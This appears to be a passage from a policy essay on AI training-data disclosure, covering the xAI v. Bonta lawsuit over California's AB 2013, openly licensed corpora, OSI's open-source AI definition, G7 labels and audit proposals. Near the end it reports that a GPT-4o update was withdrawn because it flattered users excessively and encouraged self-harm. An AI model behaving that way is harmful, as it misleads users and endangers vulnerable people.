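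xAI is itself an example, as it published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024. California's AB 2013 makes xAI describe the data behind this model too, although anyone can already download it and it is several generations old. The mixture for its newest closed model is a far more plausible secret.

### *xAI v. Bonta*

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. As a precaution, it also posted the short summary of its data described earlier, which it says reveals no secrets. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

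xAI's first claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property in this sense. xAI argues that the whole point of a trade secret is the right to keep others out, so a law that forces a company to publish one takes the property outright. It also argues, more modestly, that the law upset the reasonable expectations on which the company had invested.

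Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks the law's application to models dating back to 2022 could help xAI's claim, because companies built the older models before they knew they would have to describe the data. But the claim fails if a general summary satisfies the law. OpenAI and Anthropic had both posted general summaries by January 2026, apparently without difficulty.

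xAI's other main claim is that California is violating the First Amendment by compelling the company to speak. xAI says consumers care how well a model performs rather than what went into it, so disclosure will benefit only competitors. It also says the law is too vague because it doesn't define "dataset" or specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that dataset details could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found xAI's account of its own secrets too general and abstract (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). He also found that the list of twelve topics made the law clear enough, but said later evidence could change that finding.

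The speech claim was closer. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech. For example, before relying on a model for medical questions, a consumer might want to know whether it was trained on certain medical data. He thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning this claim, but not the likelihood that an injunction requires.

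xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit that month. Much of the argument there concerns which of three tests the judges should apply.

| Test | What California would have to show | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a law closely fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without going further than necessary | Bernal, on the early record |
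| Relaxed review of factual disclosures | That the disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, and not unjustified or unduly burdensome | California and several of its supporters |

Supporters of the law filed briefs in July. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), written with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summary to an ingredient label, which describes what went into a product without revealing how to make it. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should be more lenient towards laws that give people accurate information about products.

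The Center for AI and Digital Policy argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against models helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that without transparency about the data, nobody can tell whether a developer has removed it. This overstates what AB 2013 can do, since a developer can comply with one vague sentence about data cleaning. The argument is also stronger for closed models than for open-weight ones, which outsiders can fine-tune and test.

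A panel heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November. It is deciding only whether to block the law temporarily, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until it rules. Companies must keep publishing their summaries in the meantime.

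The court's reasoning in the xAI case may matter more than who wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI would also endanger other transparency laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Even the intermediate test would give companies stronger grounds to sue than the relaxed one. Supporters of the law quoted in the article think xAI will probably lose.

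California's lawyers say that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. This is the state's best defence, but it gets stronger as the summaries get more general, and more general summaries reveal less about a model's risk. If California demanded mixture proportions and filtering methods, analysts would have something to work with, but xAI's trade-secret claim would be much more plausible.

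### Licensed data and openly licensed text

A developer can avoid most copyright claims by paying for its data, but then it usually can't publish that data. A licence to train on a news archive doesn't normally include the right to give the archive away, and no publisher would sell that right cheaply. Of the training data for Nemotron 3, Nvidia released only what it had the right to redistribute.

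| Kind of text | If the developer names the source | If the developer publishes the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pirated books | Invites a lawsuit like those against Meta and Anthropic | Distributes pirated copies |
| Ordinary web pages | Some risk, because owners can recognise their sites | Makes further copies, which a ruling on training wouldn't cover |
| Licensed text | Usually safe, unless the contract is confidential | Breaks most licences |
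| Openly licensed or public-domain text | Safe | Allowed, if the developer follows the licence terms |

Only text in the last row can be both named and published without much worry. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known attempt to train only on such text. A team that included EleutherAI collected 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, among them scientific papers, government documents, old books and computer code. The licences had to let anyone use, change and share the text for any purpose. The team avoided some sources where people often attach open licences to work they don't own, but it couldn't rule out such mistakes.

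To measure the loss in quality, the team trained Comma, a model with 7 billion weights, on 1 trillion tokens. Its size and amount of training matched those of Meta's smallest LLaMA model, whose training data included Books3.

| Test | LLaMA 7B | Comma v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 34.8 | 42.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 19.9 | 36.5 |
| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 76.2 | 62.6 |
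| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 77.2 | 70.8 |
| Average of all eleven tests | 53.4 | 54.7 |

On average, Comma did slightly better than LLaMA. It was stronger on academic subjects and code and weaker on everyday situations, probably because its corpus has plenty of papers and manuals but few personal blogs or hobby sites. The comparison makes open data look slightly better than it is, because LLaMA was two years older and developers had since learned a lot about preparing text.

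The larger problem is the shortage of openly licensed text. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, only slightly bigger than Comma, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and scored far higher on general knowledge and code. Nobody has found anything like that much openly licensed text. Developers can repeat the text they have, but the model learns less from each repetition and becomes more likely to memorise the text. They can also generate synthetic text with another model, but if that model was trained on unlicensed books, some of the legal doubt may carry over to the synthetic text. Training only on openly licensed text is therefore realistic for a small research model, but not yet for one that has to compete at the frontier.

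Open licensing also does not make a corpus safer with respect to misuse. Scientific papers, including openly licensed biomedical papers, make up a large part of the Common Pile. Such a corpus may well contain a larger share of virology than a general web crawl, so a developer worried about biological misuse would still have to filter it.

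## Proposals for what to disclose and to whom

A developer can safely publish a corpus of openly licensed text, but nearly every competitive model was also trained on text that other people own or that describes real people. Disclosure proposals differ mainly in how they treat that text. Some people want developers to publish all of it, some would accept enough detail to build a similar model, and some would give the public a summary and let auditors see more. Many companies would rather decide for themselves what to disclose.

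### Publishing the whole corpus

James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) makes the scientific case for full publication in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). He calls releasing weights without the data "open distribution". Without the data, researchers can't study how it shaped a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly the model represents different groups, and can only guess from observing the finished system.

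For estimating risk, a full corpus also has an advantage over a description, which covers only what its writer thought worth mentioning. Someone examining the corpus can find something the developer never noticed, as happened with LAION's published list of image links.

The main reply, from Zingg and colleagues, is that owners of high-quality text rarely let anyone publish it, so developers would have to choose between a weaker model and a less open one. Landay's own standard allows for this, because HAI follows the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which he says accepts a "thoroughly documented, auditable account" of the data instead of the data. How much this exception weakens the disclosure requirement depends on who can audit that account.

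### Publishing enough to rebuild the model

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, approved its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. More than 100 participants from 27 countries had worked on it, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). To qualify, a developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and what the definition calls "data information". This must be detailed enough "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system", and it has three parts:

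1. a complete description of all the training data, including any that the developer can't share, with its provenance, scope and characteristics, and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and filtered it;
2. a list of the publicly available data and where to get it;
3. a list of the data that third parties supply, including for a fee, and where to get it.

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions, sorts training data into four classes.

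| Class | What it covers | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, change and pass on | Share it |
| Public | Data that anyone can inspect while it stays online | Give full details of where to find it |
| Obtainable | Data that others can get, perhaps by paying | Give full details of where to get it |
| Unshareable | Data that the developer can't pass on, such as personal information | Describe it in detail |

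Suppose a medical model was trained on open-access papers, public web pages, a commercial textbook collection and one hospital's patient records. Another hospital could download the papers, fetch the pages that still exist, buy the textbooks and substitute its own patients' records. Training on this data would produce a similar but not identical model.

OSI allows unshareable data mainly because the law often permits training on data that nobody may redistribute. EU copyright law has an exception of this kind, and patients may let a developer train on their records but not publish them. OSI argues that a definition requiring publication would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. *Training data access*, a comment on OSI's forum, adds that such a requirement could be unfair. Two companies might train on the same Flickr photos, but one might publish them while the other didn't for fear of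 infringing copyright. It would be odd to call only the first company's model open just because that company was more willing to risk a lawsuit.

Critics think OSI's definition lets developers call a model open source when nobody can rebuild or audit it. OSI says outsiders can adapt a qualifying system using the same information as its original developers. *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI*, another forum discussion, includes the objection that the original developers had the data itself, not a description of it. *Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1* compares such models to old freeware, which people ran at their own risk because it came without source code. Zingg and colleagues also consider OSI's data standard too loose.

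The critics are right that nobody can rebuild the same model from a description of patient records. OSI replies that its software definition doesn't demand exact reproducibility either, and that anyone who distrusts the unshareable data can retrain without it. Retraining is realistic for a small model but far too expensive for most people with a large one. An analyst auditing the training data for virology papers could search the open and public data, and pay to search the obtainable data, but would have to trust the developer's description of the unshareable data.

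So far the dispute has affected few models. When volunteers tested the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. The training data for Pythia and OLMo is public anyway. K2 Horizon, a family of six models from the Institute of Foundation Models, may be a clearer test of the compromise. According to The Drop Times' *Editor's Pick* (2026), the institute released it in September 2026 with weights, code, and either training data or detailed descriptions.

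#### Later revisions and the G7's labels

OSI had not revised the definition by the start of December 2026. Its website still listed version 1.0 on 1 December, when OSI published its *ATO 2026* (2026). All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025) describes a session that was to share news of recommendations to OSI's board on steps towards an updated version. In autumn 2026, OSI began a series of small meetings about the definition's future, described in its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

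Governments have meanwhile adopted a vocabulary of their own. On 29 May 2026, the G7 countries' digital ministers approved four non-binding labels, which OSI helped to draft:

- "Open Source AI with Open Data" comes with weights, code and the full training data;
- "Open Source AI" may leave out data only where sharing it is "legally or technically impossible", and must then describe what is missing;
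- "Open Weights AI" comes with weights and the code to run it, under an open-source licence;
- "Weights Available AI" is similar, but its licence restricts how people may use it.

As the Open Source Initiative (2026) notes, the G7 wording is stricter about withholding data than the Initiative's own definition, but it requires information about the data only where data is missing. A developer could therefore earn the top label by posting a large corpus without saying where the text came from.

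The strict wording also seems to leave no room for withholding data on safety grounds. The examples a developer uses to train its model to refuse dangerous requests may contain hazardous detail. Publishing them might be legal and technically easy, so a developer that withheld them could lose the open-source label. OSI's definition has a similar problem because it requires the complete filtering code, which would presumably include a list of hazardous keywords. OSI says the definition doesn't deal with safety, which it considers a separate conversation. That is reasonable, but it is a good reason for regulators not to treat the definition as a safety standard.

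Few developers are close to qualifying for either of the G7's open-source labels. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026), by the analyst firm RedMonk, classified half of 40 downloadable models as "Open Weights" and the other half as "Weights Available". IBM came close to qualifying as open source but hadn't published its training code. RedMonk thinks both sides of the argument about training data have a legitimate point and that no single definition can satisfy them.

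### A summary for the public and more for auditors

The EU's AI Act already divides disclosure by audience, with a summary for the public and confidential documentation for officials. Open-weight safety researchers have proposed something similar, but with more emphasis on testing.

The UK AI Security Institute considers data curation and full-access audits among the most important techniques for open-weight models. Curation is meant to reduce the risk of a release, and audits are meant to measure that risk accurately before anyone decides on a release. In a full-access audit, outside testers get the weights and can fine-tune the model as an attacker would, but they don't necessarily get the training corpus. The institute also recommends detailed public documentation and staged release, and it has written a checklist of questions for developers about how they manage a release's risks. It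 describes its ratings of the techniques as best guesses.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which Stephen Casper wrote with 21 colleagues, calls for open reporting of risk-management methods, open evaluations and standardised documentation. The paper also shows how far developers are from this. It examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025:

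| What the documentation contains on curating data for safety | Models |
|---|---|
| A dedicated section | Granite 3.3 |
| About a paragraph | gpt-oss, Nemotron Nano, Phi-4 |
| One to three sentences | Qwen 3, Gemma 3 |
| Nothing | DeepSeek R1, EXAONE Deep, LLaDA 8B, GLM-4.5 |

Only OpenAI reported testing what its model, gpt-oss, could do after harmful fine-tuning. The survey measured how much developers wrote, not how good their safeguards were, and a developer that reported nothing may still have filtered its data. Some of the passages it counted concern safety fine-tuning rather than the filtering of pretraining data, so the table overstates how much developers disclosed about filtering.

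The best argument for disclosing different things to different audiences is that some useful tests need data that nobody should publish. OpenAI didn't test how much gpt-oss would improve if someone trained it on the documents its filters had removed. An auditor could run that test on OpenAI's machines and publish only the change in scores. The public would then learn how much protection the filters gave, without anyone else getting the documents.

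Auditors who have permission to see training data also need the means to use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release, which makes a component available, from access, which depends on whether people have the resources, tools and documentation to use it. They estimate that the chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B locally cost at least $200,000, although anyone may download the weights. Datasets also become harder to use as they grow. The Pile takes up about 1.3 terabytes, which they consider relatively easy to host. At roughly four bytes a token, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take up 60 terabytes, and searching it would require an even larger index. A university might learn more from a search tool on the developer's servers than from permission to download everything. For sensitive datasets, Solaiman and colleagues say that secure storage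 and sharing are necessary to prevent misuse.

The drawback of restricted access is that everyone else has to trust the people who have it. If the developer chooses its auditors, it can pick lenient ones, and a confidentiality agreement can stop them from publishing what they find. Researchers who work without an invitation may face legal risks, since *Open Technical Problems* reports that some major open-weight developers put legal or technical obstacles in the way of good-faith safety testing. Restricted access would work better if a regulator chose the auditors and required them to publish their methods and main results.

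### Leaving it to developers

xAI's lawsuit against California is the clearest attempt to keep disclosure voluntary. A milder version of the position appears in NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from 25 organisations that include Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Mozilla. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but they warn against "premature restrictions on open models". They want public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They don't mention a duty to disclose training data, so some of them might accept one.

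The argument for voluntary disclosure is that developers know which details are valuable secrets and which would help an attacker, while a legislator has to write one rule for everyone. Some developers, including IBM and Ai2, disclose a lot without being required to.

The developers with the most influential models have disclosed little, because disclosure would expose them to legal and competitive harm while mostly benefiting others. The signatories argue that openness makes AI safer because many people can examine a model and find its faults. If this argument holds for weights, it seems to hold for training data too, except where the data is private, licensed or dangerous.

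### Item by item

A corpus is too varied for one disclosure rule. The table shows how useful each kind of information is for estimating the marginal risk of misuse, the drawbacks of disclosing it, and who would see it. The last column combines the EU's approach with the researchers' recommendations, because no single proposal covers all nine items. If disclosure were voluntary, the developer would choose the audience for every item.

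| Item | Value for the estimate | Main cost | If developers publish the corpus | Under OSI's definition | With a public summary and audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Moderate | Lawsuits, lost secrets | Public | Public | Largest sources public, full list to auditors |
| Mixture | Low to moderate | Lost secrets | Public | Public, through data descriptions and code | Broad shares public, exact shares to auditors |
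| Filter description | Moderate | May help someone evade the filter | Public only if the developer adds it | Public, including code | Outline public, working filter to auditors |
| Filter effect | High | Cost of testing | Outsiders must measure it | Outsiders must measure it | Public |
| Removed hazardous data | Moderate to high | Saves attackers work | Not included | Not required, but code and sources may let people recover it | Auditors, in a secure setting |
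| Test overlap | High for public tests | Low | Anyone can measure it | Anyone can measure it, except in unshareable data | Public |
| Personal data | Very low | Harm to the people concerned | Public unless removed | Description public | Description public, exact-phrase search for those affected |
| Licensed works | Low | Breach of contract | Public, so most are unusable | Public list of where to get them | Outline public, list to auditors |
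| Synthetic data | Moderate | Lost secrets, disputes over distillation | Public | Public if shareable, otherwise described | Teacher model's name public, text to auditors |

Much of the downside of publishing a corpus comes from personal data and licensed works, which help very little in estimating misuse. Knowing that a corpus contains someone's phone number or a particular novel doesn't help an analyst judge whether the model could assist with a biological attack. A developer could leave personal data and licensed works out of the published corpus without making the estimate noticeably worse, provided an auditor confirmed that nothing hazardous was hidden among them.

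Measurements of a training-data filter's effect are valuable and safe to publish, but neither publishing the corpus nor meeting OSI's definition guarantees that they will be disclosed. The definition requires the code for validation and testing but not the results. Developers could also easily report the overlap between their training data and each public benchmark. A single percentage per benchmark, with the method used to calculate it, would be enough to correct most scores.

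A data filter's measured effect is more useful than its description for judging a released model, but the description is more useful for predicting the next one. Data sources and mixture mostly help an analyst decide what to test. For synthetic data, the teacher model's name is more useful than most of the generated text because it helps analysts forecast which similar models will follow. Disclosing the name has little downside for the developer unless the developer broke the terms set by the teacher model's owner.

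### Should open-weight developers disclose more than closed ones?

The strongest reason for a heavier duty is that an open release can't be undone. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed GPT-4o model after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which was getting more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face by the time *Open Technical Problems* appeared. So if a problem in the training data might change the decision to release a model, somebody has to find it before the release.

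According to OSI's 2025 report on its definition, developers who build on open-weight models need to know about the original training data to check for copyright problems, personal information and poisoning. A fault in one popular model can spread to thousands of modified copies, whose developers can't investigate the original data because they have never seen it.

On the other hand, open-weight developers already reveal more. Anyone can fine-tune their models, measure how well the data filters worked and extract memorised text. The public can't do any of this properly with a closed model, so a written account of a closed model's data and filters adds more to public knowledge.

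Extra duties could also make openness less attractive. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* warned during the drafting of the definition that added burdens discourage organisations from being transparent about their sources. Pressure on open developers has since grown. In August 2026, the Initiative's *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* reported that the US government was considering trade block-lists and executive orders aimed at open models.

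On the invented index, yearly harm is 107 when similar open models already exist and 108 after one more release. If a careful developer kept its model closed because of a disclosure duty, that would prevent at most 1 point of harm. People would lose a well-documented model and probably use one of the others, whose developers may have disclosed nothing. Keeping the model closed could prevent much more harm if it were far more capable than any open rival.

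The amount of disclosure could depend on a model's capability, and the timing on how the developer plans to release it. Developers of equally capable models would publish the same information about how they filtered the training data and how much it overlapped with test sets, whether the models were open or closed. But an open-weight developer would have to finish its audit before publishing the weights, while a closed provider could reasonably launch a limited service first and correct problems as auditors found them. A hobbyist who posts a small fine-tuned model would need to disclose little more than the name of the original model and a description of the added data.
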